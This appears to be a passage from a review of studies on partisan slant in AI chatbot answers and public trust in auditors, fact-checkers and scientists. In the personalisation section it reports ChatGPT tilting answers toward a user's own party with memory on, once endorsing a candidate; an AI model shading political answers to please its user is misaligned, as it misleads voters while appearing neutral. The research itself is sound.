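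The television study by Vallone and colleagues found the opposite pattern. On its nine-point scale, where 5 meant fair treatment of Israel, pro-Israeli students gave an average of 2.9 and pro-Arab students 6.7. The midpoint between these averages was 4.8, so their shared lean was only 0.2 points, while half the gap between them was 1.9 points. Each group thought the same programmes favoured the other side, which is the full form of hostile media perception. If AI answers had the same effect, Democrats would have called them right-leaning, but they mostly did not.

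The party gap does fit a milder version, in which people see more bias against their own side in a text than their opponents see, but it fits other explanations equally well. If people judge slant partly by how far a text is from their own opinion, Republicans will see more of it in a left-leaning answer than Democrats will, without meaning to. Republicans may also have judged the answers correctly while Democrats failed to notice a lean that suited them. The ratings show how much the parties disagree, but not which is closer to the truth.

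Agreement between raters from both parties does not prove that the models lean left. By 2025, people in both parties could have heard that AI was left-wing, and raters knew the text came from an AI even when the model's name was hidden. But a general belief about AI would affect every anonymous answer equally, so it can't explain why raters saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's answers as in Google's.

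The researchers' experiment with a neutrality prompt is even stronger evidence that people were responding to the text. When instructed to take a neutral stance, models used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and raters saw less left slant in the new answers. The change was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. The company and the question were the same, so the difference must have come from the wording. At least part of the Republican complaint is therefore about something a developer can change. The experiment doesn't show whether raters valued the balance itself or only the vocabulary that signals it.

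Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers seen as unslanted higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party. Hall concludes that Americans mostly want neutral answers rather than flattering ones. That may be right, but people who like an answer because they agree with it may not notice its slant, so some one-sided answers could have been rated as unslanted. To test this, a researcher would need to know in advance which answers were one-sided.

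### Answers that both sides approve of

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people from both parties rated AI answers. It also proposes a new definition of neutrality, based on whether people on both sides of an issue approve of an answer. A model that refuses to answer has no slant, but it may not satisfy anyone.

The researchers chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy, and found ten questions about each, nearly all from Reddit. Some questions were neutral, and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick answered every question in their usual way. Newer systems have since overtaken all five models. GPT-5.4 also wrote three other answers to each question: one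 that argued only the conservative side, one that argued only the liberal side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph of equal length.

The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and then rated one anonymous answer on each. The researchers converted agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 ("Strongly Disagree") to 1 ("Strongly Agree"). Since 0.5 is indifference and 0.75 is plain agreement, a group's score of 0.60 means it was lukewarm, not that 60% of its members approved.

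The definition works as follows. For a question *x* and a possible answer *y*, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the average approval scores from the two sides. Some answers are wasteful, because another answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers left after discarding these make up the Pareto frontier, written P(x). The answer with *maximum equal approval*, y*, is the one on the frontier for which the two sides' scores are closest:

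y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

"Argmin" means the answer with the smallest difference. For each kind of answer, the table gives its average approval over all 20 issues, the number of issues on which it was on the frontier, and the number on which it had maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
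| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |

The averages show why the frontier is necessary. Grok's default answers and GPT's balanced ones both have a gap of 0.01 between the sides, so they would tie if equality were the only test. But GPT's balanced answers score higher with both sides, so Grok's are off the frontier and are excluded, as are Gemini's and Llama's for the same reason. GPT's balanced answers win because they have the smallest gap of those that remain. The gap is 0.06 for Claude's default answers, 0.12 for GPT's default answers, and 0.26 and 0.28 for the one-sided arguments.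 Stray and colleagues did this calculation separately for each of the 20 issues, and the balanced answer won on 12.

The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased the liberal side more, the same direction of lean that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found by a different method. GPT's default answers produced a gap of 0.12 between the sides, a little over two-fifths of the 0.28 gap produced by its openly liberal arguments.

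Grok's average gap was small, but its results varied widely around that average, as they did in Khetan and Khetan's role-play test. Liberals liked its answers more than conservatives did on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while conservatives liked them more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy.

The study grouped participants by their position on each issue, not by party, so a Republican who thinks abortion should be legal counts as liberal on that issue. Most participants took liberal positions on some of their four issues and conservative positions on others, and views on labour unions and the death penalty only loosely followed the left-right divide. The gap between Democrats and Republicans could therefore be different. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, most of them women, and the researchers had to raise the payment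 to recruit enough conservatives. Conservatives who take surveys about AI for money may have fewer objections to AI than other conservatives do.

### What balance costs

The researchers knew which answers were one-sided, so they could measure how much approval dropped when an answer also presented the other side. On average, it dropped only about 8% in both groups. Conservatives gave arguments for their own side 0.74 and balanced answers 0.68, and liberals gave them 0.75 and 0.69. If hostile media perception were strong here, both groups would have seen the balanced answers as attacks, and approval would have dropped much further.

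Approval fell further on some issues. On abortion, conservatives approved of the balanced answer 26% less than of the one that took their side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. Stray and colleagues say that these participants objected to including the other side at all, since every balanced answer gave the two sides the same space. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such objections fit one of Vallone and colleagues' explanations for hostile media perception. But even with equal space, GPT's arguments for one side may have been weak on some issues.

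Participants readily accepted balanced answers, but their judgements of fairness are less reassuring. When an answer presented both sides instead of only the participant's own, agreement that it was "fair" fell by 2% or less, so people thought a one-sided answer in their favour was about as fair as a balanced one. This supports the less encouraging explanation of Hall's finding, because raters like these could easily describe an answer as unslanted when it simply agreed with them.

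The researchers asked about approval, fairness, bias, the quality of the summary and whether the answer included the participant's view. Responses to these questions were closely related to each other and to whether participants trusted the AI and would use it. Stray and colleagues take this as a good sign, because if both sides highly approve of an AI, both would probably also trust it. But it also suggests that people form a general impression of an answer and base all their ratings on it. When members of a party call a chatbot "biased", they may mean little more than that they didn't like what they read.

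Participants rated balanced answers very low 4% of the time, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. Of the comments on the very low ratings of balanced answers, about one in ten complained of false balance, meaning that the answer treated the two sides as equals when they weren't, and one in five complained that the text was unclear or incoherent.

The definition itself also draws objections because it gives both sides equal weight even if 80% of people are on one of them. Stray and colleagues reply that smaller groups often have less power, and that the formula could weight approval by the size of each side if people preferred that. Some critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing order. The researchers answer that they start by treating both sides equally because people also dispute which side has more power.

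A further problem would arise if companies trained their models on such scores and treated approval as the measure of neutrality, because each side would have a reason to mark down fair answers to pull the models in its own direction. Participants in this study had nothing to gain from a dishonest rating. The finding that balance reduced approval very little is therefore evidence about people who lack that incentive.

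### Slant and accuracy

Hall acknowledged to Harrison that users may see a false answer as neutral and a true one as biased, and called neutrality "not a panacea". In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Raters looking only for partisan slant might have found nothing wrong with that answer.

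A Democrat could dismiss all the ratings by arguing that where the facts favour Democrats, an accurate model will look left-leaning, and a company that corrects the lean will make its model worse. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reply that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle. They add that Democrats and independents also saw slant, so they doubt that people were mistaking facts for bias.

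The reply is persuasive for the death penalty. Two people can agree about deterrence and wrongful convictions and still disagree about whether a murderer deserves to die, so a model that gives only one side's values has left something out. The reply is less persuasive for tariffs, which were also on the list, because their effects are partly a factual matter. The point about Democrats is helpful but not decisive, because a Democrat who says an answer favours Democrats may be describing it rather than complaining. However, Grimmer's account suggests the survey used the word "biased".

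Stray and colleagues also kept to questions about values, asking about carbon taxes, for example, but not about whether the climate is changing. They reject the idea that a neutral AI never changes anyone's mind, because such an AI would have to hide the facts most likely to change minds. They expect their own standard to push models towards accuracy, since people will object to misleading arguments for the other side, but say this still needs testing.

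Participants read a short answer with no chance to check it, so approval from both sides may show that an answer is acceptable rather than accurate. Among the comments on strongly disliked default answers, 49% complained that the answer was one-sided, while only 6% mentioned a factual mistake. The answers may have contained few mistakes, but people who can't easily spot an error can't lower their rating because of it.

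### AI judges and human raters

Many auditors use AI judges because surveying thousands of people whenever a company releases a model is expensive. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested models as substitutes for their human raters and found that the models performed badly. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write a more neutral answer when instructed to, but couldn't "assess bias in the same way that our respondents could".

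Hall uses this result to criticize the self-evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025, which both used the companies' own models as judges. If training gave a model a political lean, the same lean may distort its judgments of neutrality. Human ratings can test for this distortion. Hall adds that the public is unlikely to trust a company that evaluates its own models, even if the evaluations are accurate.

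Other researchers have found closer agreement between AI and human judges. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five AI models scored the partisanship of 250 television news segments that people had also scored. The models' scores accounted for 75% to 84% of the variation in the average human score. Grok did about as well as GPT-4o and Gemini, although earlier studies had found that these models lean in different directions.

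AI answers seem to be harder to judge than television. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a panel of three AI judges with three human annotators on 100 political answers from chatbots. The correlation was 0.626, so the AI scores accounted for about 39% (0.626 squared) of the variation in the human scores, roughly half the figure for television. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by taking the answers from the condition in which the AI judges agreed with each other least. The test was also small, and the annotators were volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory.

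The difference may arise because texts are easier to rank when their politics are far apart. Television segments run from openly conservative to openly liberal, while most chatbot answers are hedged and fall near the middle. If this explanation is right, AI judges will be most reliable on strongly partisan material and least reliable on the polite, slightly tilted answers that auditors most want them to score.

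Even a high correlation doesn't show that a score of zero means neutral, and Rozado's check against ratings of news outlets has the same limitation. A single score also can't match both parties' ratings when the parties disagree. An AI judge trained to predict the average rater would give scores between those of Democrats and Republicans, so it would report less left slant than Republicans see and more than Democrats see. To predict how both will react, it would have to produce a separate score for each.

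### When each party gets different answers

In all the blind studies, Democrats and Republicans read the same texts, but in everyday use they may see different ones. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, while auditors usually query models through the developer interface, which has no such memory. Fortune (2025) reported an MIT finding that models' answers about elections changed, to varying degrees, when users mentioned details such as being a Democrat.

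The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Princeton researchers recruited them between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. A browser extension sent the same political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary each time, and asking twice let the researchers subtract this ordinary variation from the difference that memory made.

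Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The judges found only 2 outright recommendations in ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised.

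The average effect is tiny. The researchers convert 0.12 standard deviations to roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale, so memory would move the answers a Democrat and a Republican get to the same question less than 0.2 points apart on average. Individual answers sometimes differed much more. In one example from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Michigan Democrat asked for voting advice and named protecting democracy as the top concern. The judges scored ChatGPT's reply without memory as neutral and its reply with memory, which endorsed the Democratic candidate, as −3. Answers also vary by chance, so a single pair is weak evidence. The researchers warn that their figures may change, and they have not shown that human readers would notice the difference.

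Personalisation can't explain why Republicans saw more left slant than Democrats in the blind studies, because everyone read the same answers. In daily use, it should if anything have the opposite effect. If both judge accurately, a Republican whose ChatGPT has moved slightly to the right should see less left slant, and a Democrat whose ChatGPT has moved to the left should see more.

But personalisation does give people an honest reason to disagree with an audit. A Republican who reads that ChatGPT leans left may find that their own account seems fairly balanced, and a Democrat who reads that it is neutral may have an account that is not neutral. Both would be right about the answers they get, and the auditor could still be right about how the model answers without memory. The average effect is small, so personalisation probably explains only a little of the disagreement so far, but it could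 explain more if companies make chatbots adapt further to their users.

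## Surveys of trust in AI, fact-checkers and science

The wary reader in the earlier example gave the auditor a 30% chance of being honest. Real readers also have opinions about the people who tested a chatbot and the company that made it before they see the result. No pollster appears to have asked Americans about AI auditors specifically, so the nearest evidence is what people think of AI companies, fact-checkers and scientists.

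### How the parties changed places on AI

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 American adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans on both questions (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The table shows the percentages who answered "not too much" or "none", with the August 2024 figures from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

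| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

The 2026 figure for each party has a margin of error of a little over two points, so the current gaps of 13 and 12 points are not sampling noise. Among all adults, distrust of companies was 59% in both years because Republicans' confidence rose by about as much as Democrats' fell.

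"The US government" meant Joe Biden's administration in August 2024 and Trump's in February 2026, so a Democrat could change their answer without changing their mind about AI or regulation. The question about companies doesn't have this problem, and answers to it changed less than half as much.

Pew found that most people in both parties lacked confidence in the companies, so a company that publishes a self-evaluation may face a sceptical majority on each side. But Pew didn't ask whether people believe companies' test results, and someone can think a company is careless with AI and still believe its results.

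The Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, shows a similar shift for particular companies. Its pollsters first ask a sample of people (6,226, according to Axios (2026)) which companies come to mind, and then have people rate those companies. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. It also reported an average partisan gap of only 2.3 points for the ten best-rated companies, though a company probably needs support from both parties to reach the top ten.

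The partisan gap for Anthropic was just 1 point. That is surprising if Republicans simply follow their leaders, because the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Perhaps many Republicans hadn't heard about the dispute, since only 6% of adults in Pew's survey used Anthropic's Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT. Caltech researchers also found that the share of people who had heard of the AI companies differed by party. If people rate only companies they know, the Democrats and Republicans who rated Anthropic may not be typical of their parties.

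The head of the Harris Poll said that the AI firms, apart from Anthropic, had "all shifted to the right". This claim is about the firms' reputations, but in the Brookings tests only Grok's answers had clearly moved. A company's political image can therefore change without a change in its model's slant, and a Democrat who now associates OpenAI with Trump may be surprised to read that ChatGPT leans left.

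News reports can also exaggerate these shifts. The Washington Times (2026), a conservative newspaper, wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. Yet it also reported that 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

### Which way people think chatbots lean

Knowing which way someone already thinks chatbots lean would be more useful for predicting how they will react to a bias audit. But no representative survey appears to have asked Americans which party chatbots favour and published the answers by party.

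Pollsters have long asked whether the news is politically biased, and they could easily ask the same question about chatbots. In April, Rasmussen Reports asked 1,090 likely voters whether most news organisations were biased in favour of Democrats, biased in favour of Republicans, or "pretty much objective and neutral" (*Questions*, 2026).

The closest substitute is a poll of 2,585 people in June for The Center Square, a news service. Power 107's *Poll* reports that 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events, and that the parties gave fairly similar answers. But the question combines accuracy with bias and doesn't distinguish the direction of the perceived bias. A Republican who thinks ChatGPT is left-wing and a Democrat who thinks it serves Trump's friends would both say they don't trust it. DiGiuseppe and Robison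 found a party difference among participants who had read no warning, but those participants were not a representative sample.

People doubt AI's accuracy as well as its fairness. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults in July and August by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 9% were very or extremely confident that information from AI, chatbots or search results was factual, while 49% had little or no confidence. The published summary does not break down these answers by party.

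### Why estimates of election use differ

Between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, "depending on how you ask", according to the Algorithms+Elections Project. The surveys below, all from 2026, cover overlapping but different activities.

| Source | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | 5,273 adults, October | People using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
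| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, February | People who ever get news from chatbots | 13% |
| Caucus AI | 1,892 registered voters, May | People likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, March | People who did not say they "never" use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |

The lowest figure comes from Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), which also used the narrowest question. Pew asked about only one kind of information and one year's elections, less than a month before polling day. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports what voters expected to do, which may differ from what they did.

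The highest figure in the table, 44%, comes from a question that assumes people use chatbots for politics. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked for people's reasons "when using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics", and those who never did so had to choose an option saying that. The figure is hard to believe because only 49% of adults in Pew's February survey used chatbots at all. If both figures were right, about nine in ten chatbot users would consult them about politics, yet only 27% of Pew's users got news from them. Verasight's respondents may also use AI more than most people do.

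A figure of 40% is more plausible if "AI" includes the summaries above search results, which 60% of adults told Pew they read. In the Caucus AI survey, 62% of voters expected to learn about candidates through Google Search, and many of them may get political information from AI without thinking of it as AI use.

Percentages within a single survey can also refer to different groups. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), the 8% of adults who use chatbots for this purpose make up 15% of chatbot users. Of those who did so, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which is about 3% of all adults.

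Caucus AI found that similar shares of people planning to vote for Democrats (15%) and Republicans (17%) were likely to consult a chatbot about candidates. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so they can't compare an audit's result with their own experience. They have to judge it by what they have heard about the companies and by who did the testing.

### The standing of fact-checkers and scientists

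Auditors, like fact-checkers, apply a standard to somebody else's statements and announce a verdict that one party may dislike. Political Wire's *Most Republicans Say Fact Checkers Are Biased* (2019) reports a Pew survey in which 70% of Republicans, 47% of independents and 29% of Democrats said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. Nearly all the rest said fact-checkers deal fairly with all sides.

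That is a gap of 41 points, much wider than the current gaps on AI. But the survey is seven years old, and a single survey can't show a trend. Politicians and technology companies have often argued about fact-checking and moderation since then. In 2025, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Either party's opinion could have changed, so the 2019 figures are best read as evidence that fact-checkers can divide the parties this sharply.

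Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,111 people about their confidence in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". In the results, published in January 2026, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence. The 25-point gap had barely changed in a year.

The partisan gap in confidence in scientists is far wider than before the COVID-19 pandemic because Republicans became less confident while Democrats' views stayed about the same, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reported that confidence among all adults fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in 2023, then rose to 76% in 2024. It is now 77%, and about two in three Republicans are still confident. These figures support Pearson's *The surprising truth about trust in science* (2026), which disputes the common belief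 that trust in science has collapsed.

Even among college graduates, nearly all Democrats but only 70% of Republicans had confidence in scientists, according to Health Populi's *In the U.S., belief and trust in science and scientists is tied* (2026).

Republicans therefore probably trust an academic auditor more at first than one who resembles a fact-checker. The Pew questions differ, so the sizes of the two gaps aren't strictly comparable. People asked about "scientists" may also think of medical researchers rather than political scientists who study chatbots.

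YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026) measures net trust, the share of people who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy. Among Democrats, net trust fell in a year by 13 points for The Washington Post, which published its own audit in June, and by 32 points for CBS. An auditor can't count on the trust a publisher had a year earlier, even from the party that usually likes the publisher more.

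In the AP-NORC survey, which asked people what makes information factual, 71% said it was very or extremely important that information explains how it was gathered, and 63% that it offers more than one viewpoint. Only 21% said the same of information they agreed with. These answers are only weakly encouraging for auditors, because they can't rule out motivated reasoning. If Kunda was right about the "illusion of objectivity", a motivated reader would also sincerely say that agreement doesn't matter.

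### What a party gap cannot show

As with a rejected audit, the figures alone don't show people's motives. Democrats may distrust AI companies more than Republicans do because they want to think badly of businesses close to Trump, because they have learned of good reasons for doubt, or because they are copying politicians they admire.

These explanations are hard to separate even in a single case. Brookings lists events that have worried Democrats, including Apple's Tim Cook giving Trump a plaque on a 24-karat gold base and Amazon announcing a $40 million licensing deal for a documentary about Melania Trump. A Democrat may reasonably treat these events as evidence of whom a company wants to please. But they also show which side the company seems to be on, which may be enough to turn someone who wants an enemy against it. Tappin and colleagues raised the same difficulty about party labels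 in experiments.

A party gap may not come from politics. Democrats use AI in 16% more of their work activities than Republicans do, but Bloom and Makridis found that the party gap in AI use disappears after controlling for education, industry and occupation. Democrats are more likely to have jobs that suit AI. This finding is about use, not trust, but differences in age and education between the parties could also explain part of a gap in trust.

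Another weakness of trust surveys is that people who trust nobody are unlikely to answer them. Only about 3% of the people Pew originally tried to recruit completed the February survey. Pollsters can weight their samples to match the population's age, race and education, but not its level of trust, which no census records. Distrust may therefore be higher than the published figures, and the measured party gap may be wrong if distrustful people in one party are more likely to refuse than those in the other.

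### Whether distrust is a fixed trait of one side

In Pew's surveys, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to distrust the government on AI in 2024, but 13 points less likely in 2026. A fixed trait can't produce both results, which counts strongly against explaining the 2019 figures on fact-checkers and the gap on scientists by saying that Republicans are simply more distrustful.

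Most of the rise in Democrats' distrust of the government on AI, from 54% in 2024 to 74%, must have come from people who changed their answers rather than their party. For departures alone to explain the rise, 27 of every 100 Democrats would have had to leave the party, all of them from the 46 who did not distrust the government in 2024. That would have left 54 distrustful Democrats out of 73, or 74%. The Democratic Party did not lose members on anything like that scale.

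A more flexible version of the idea is that partisans on both sides distrust whatever their opponents control. This fits the question about regulation well, and other surveys too. Democrats' distrust of government information declined under Biden and rose sharply when Trump returned, according to Iron Mountain Daily News (2026). Now 60% of Democrats have low trust in federal information about crime, compared with 32% of Republicans. Independents became more distrustful under Biden but have not shifted under Trump. If the information had plainly become worse, independents might have noticed too, although they may have been paying less attention.

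Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to think the United States is losing ground in science, a reversal since 2023. According to The Spokesman-Review's account of Pew's figures, 65% of Democrats now think so, up 28 points since 2023, compared with 32% of Republicans, down 12 points. The 2023 figures were therefore 37% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans.

Confidence in scientists doesn't follow this pattern. Republicans' confidence began to fall while Trump was still president, and it did not recover noticeably in the first year of his second term. Some party gaps therefore reverse within two years while others last, and nobody knows which a gap in trust in AI auditors would do.

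The reversal offers a way to test why people reject a company's self-evaluation. If an evaluation finds no slant and readers mainly judge it by how much they trust AI companies, Democrats should now doubt it more than Republicans do. If readers mainly go by what they want to hear, Republicans should doubt it more, because many of them want confirmation that chatbots lean left. Greater doubt among Republicans would not prove a motive, since they may also find the result less plausible. Greater doubt among Democrats would be more informative, because a wish to believe that chatbots are fair would not easily explain it.

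## Experiments on what makes a finding credible to both parties

Auditors can choose who announces a result, who scores the answers and how much to explain, but they can do little about a party's general opinion of AI companies or scientists. Researchers have tested several of these choices, though on rumours, news headlines and social media posts rather than AI audits. Such choices can raise both parties' trust in a finding without narrowing the gap between them. They can also narrow the gap by lowering one party's trust, which should not count as a success.

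### Messengers who speak against their own side

Bias can't easily explain why someone would say something that hurts their own side. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested whether such a speaker could correct the false rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would require elderly patients to discuss options including euthanasia with government officials.

In May 2010, 1,596 Americans took part. A control group read no story. Everyone else read the rumour, either alone or with a correction from organisations representing doctors and retired people. In some versions, the correction also came from either a Republican senator or a Democratic congressman who had helped to write that part of the law.

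In the control group, 50% of people rejected the rumour, compared with 58% of those who read the Republican's correction. But all three corrections raised rejection by about ten points compared with the rumour alone, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, the Republican's correction worked best with members of both parties, but its lead over the Democrat's could still be due to chance. Many readers of news about audits probably skim, so they may not notice who is speaking.

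The messenger had a clearer effect on opinions of the law itself. Attentive readers supported it least after reading the Democrat's correction, and significantly less than after reading the Republican's. When Berinsky questioned attentive readers again about a week later, rejection of the rumour had fallen by about ten points among those who had read the Republican's correction, and the groups no longer differed significantly. The experiment is only modest evidence that using an unlikely messenger works in practice, although the logic behind it is sound.

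Berinsky also warns that repeating a rumour to deny it can make it more familiar, and so more believable. This could apply to audits, because an auditor who clears a chatbot of bias has to repeat the charge. But the evidence is thin. In a second experiment with 1,000 people, some answered quiz questions that repeated the rumour. The effect of this repetition narrowly missed statistical significance among people who had read only the rumour, and was not detectable among people who had also read a correction.

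### The cost of distrust and of taking sides

Auditors can't always find an unlikely messenger, and one party may distrust whoever does the work. Many Republicans already distrust fact-checkers. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 people judged true and false news posts. Some participants saw warning labels on most of the false posts, and others saw no labels.

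On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%, or nearly half and about two-thirds of the average effects. *Partisan Fact-Checkers’ Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals’ Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) extends this finding to fact-checkers with a political leaning.

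An organisation can also lose trust through its own choices. In October 2020, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In the summer of 2021, Floyd Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* as an informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Among Biden supporters, it raised trust in *Nature* as an informed source by only 0.11 and did not significantly change trust in its impartiality. Zhang then offered everyone articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Of the Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement, 37% asked for *Nature*'s article,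 and the share was 14 points lower among those who had. The news also slightly reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally.

Trump supporters' loss of trust in *Nature* looks largely reasonable. Those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure that the journal had made one. People who are only learning about a source should react most to what they didn't know. But an unpleasant surprise might also cause more anger, so the pattern doesn't rule out a partisan motive.

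In Zhang's experiment, *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal far more than it raised Biden supporters' trust, and it did not noticeably change anyone's view of the candidates. An auditor who endorses a politician should expect a similar result. But the experiment doesn't show that an auditor who stays out of politics will win both parties' trust, since Trump supporters who hadn't been told about the endorsement also trusted *Nature* less than Biden supporters did.

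The endorsement also didn't significantly affect whether people believed a statement attributed to *Nature* that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. People may have already made up their minds, but the result also fits Martel and Rand's finding that people may accept a particular claim from a source they distrust.

### Explanations, crowds and wording

On the social network X, users write "community notes" that explain why a post is misleading, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. The system favours notes that people with different viewpoints rate as helpful, which makes it a popular model for judging political content. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) tested whether Americans trust these notes more than simple labels.

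In one experiment, 1,810 participants, balanced by party, saw 36 posts, half of them misleading. A control group saw no fact-checks. The other participants saw either a label saying that experts had found a post misleading, the same label attributed to community fact-checkers, or a note with an explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for the expert label, 0.57 for the community label and 0.63 for the note.

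When the crowd gave only a verdict, people trusted it slightly less than the experts, so the explanation made the difference. The experiment did not test explanations by experts, which people might have trusted as much as the notes or more. Users with diverse viewpoints had already approved every note, so the results can't show how much that approval contributes to trust.

Explanations raised trust among supporters of both Biden and Trump, but did not narrow the gap between them. Replacing an expert label with an explanatory note raised trust by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points among Biden supporters, depending on which side the post favoured, and by 2.3 to 4.2 points among Trump supporters. The smallest gain came when Trump supporters read a correction to a post that favoured their own side. An auditor who explains each verdict can therefore expect more trust from both parties, but perhaps also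 a slightly wider gap between them.

The content of the explanation matters too. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, a study of notes posted on X, found that links to external sources were the most important factor in whether users rated a note helpful. The rating system also penalised politically one-sided notes. The study did not assign links at random, so notes that were better in other ways may also have had more links.

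Auditors might also choose milder words to reassure the other party. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this approach in *Can AI Debias the News?*, using opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. An AI model replaced emotional words with gentler synonyms, such as "criticism" for "attack". The 176 Republicans whose answers they analysed did not trust the softened headlines more, find them more complete or become more open to the argument.

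Deeper rewrites worked better, making conservatives more trusting and more willing to engage without alienating liberals. One changed the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". But the new headline also makes a weaker claim, because it reports only that some people hold a view, and conservatives may have trusted it more for that reason. An auditor who wrote that a chatbot "is viewed as" leaning left might get the same benefit, but would no longer be reporting the audit's result.

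Auditors also can't safely use AI models to test their wording. Feroz and Kunst had six models answer as simulated Republicans, and all six predicted that the gentler synonyms would help. In one model's simulation, the synonyms raised trust by 0.27 points on a seven-point scale. Among real readers, trust rose by only 0.05 points, which was not statistically significant.

A persuasive report can also have unwanted effects. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Common remedies for misinformation corrected false beliefs but also made people more sceptical. If audits work the same way, a report that gives only a chatbot's failures could lead readers to doubt its accurate answers as well. Reporting how many answers were balanced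 might help, and would be fairer in any case.

### AI as the messenger

Many auditors use AI judges, so it matters whether partisans accept an AI's verdict more readily than a person's. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment by Myojung Chung and colleagues in which 645 Americans read a false social media post about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a fact-check. The researchers attributed the fact-check to human experts, AI, a crowd, or experts working with AI.

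Partisans found a correction less credible when it helped the other party. The AI and crowd labels significantly reduced this difference, but it persisted under the expert and combined labels. Average credibility was almost the same under the AI and human expert labels, and lowest under the crowd label. The AI label therefore performed better than the crowd label, which also reduced the partisan difference but was less convincing.

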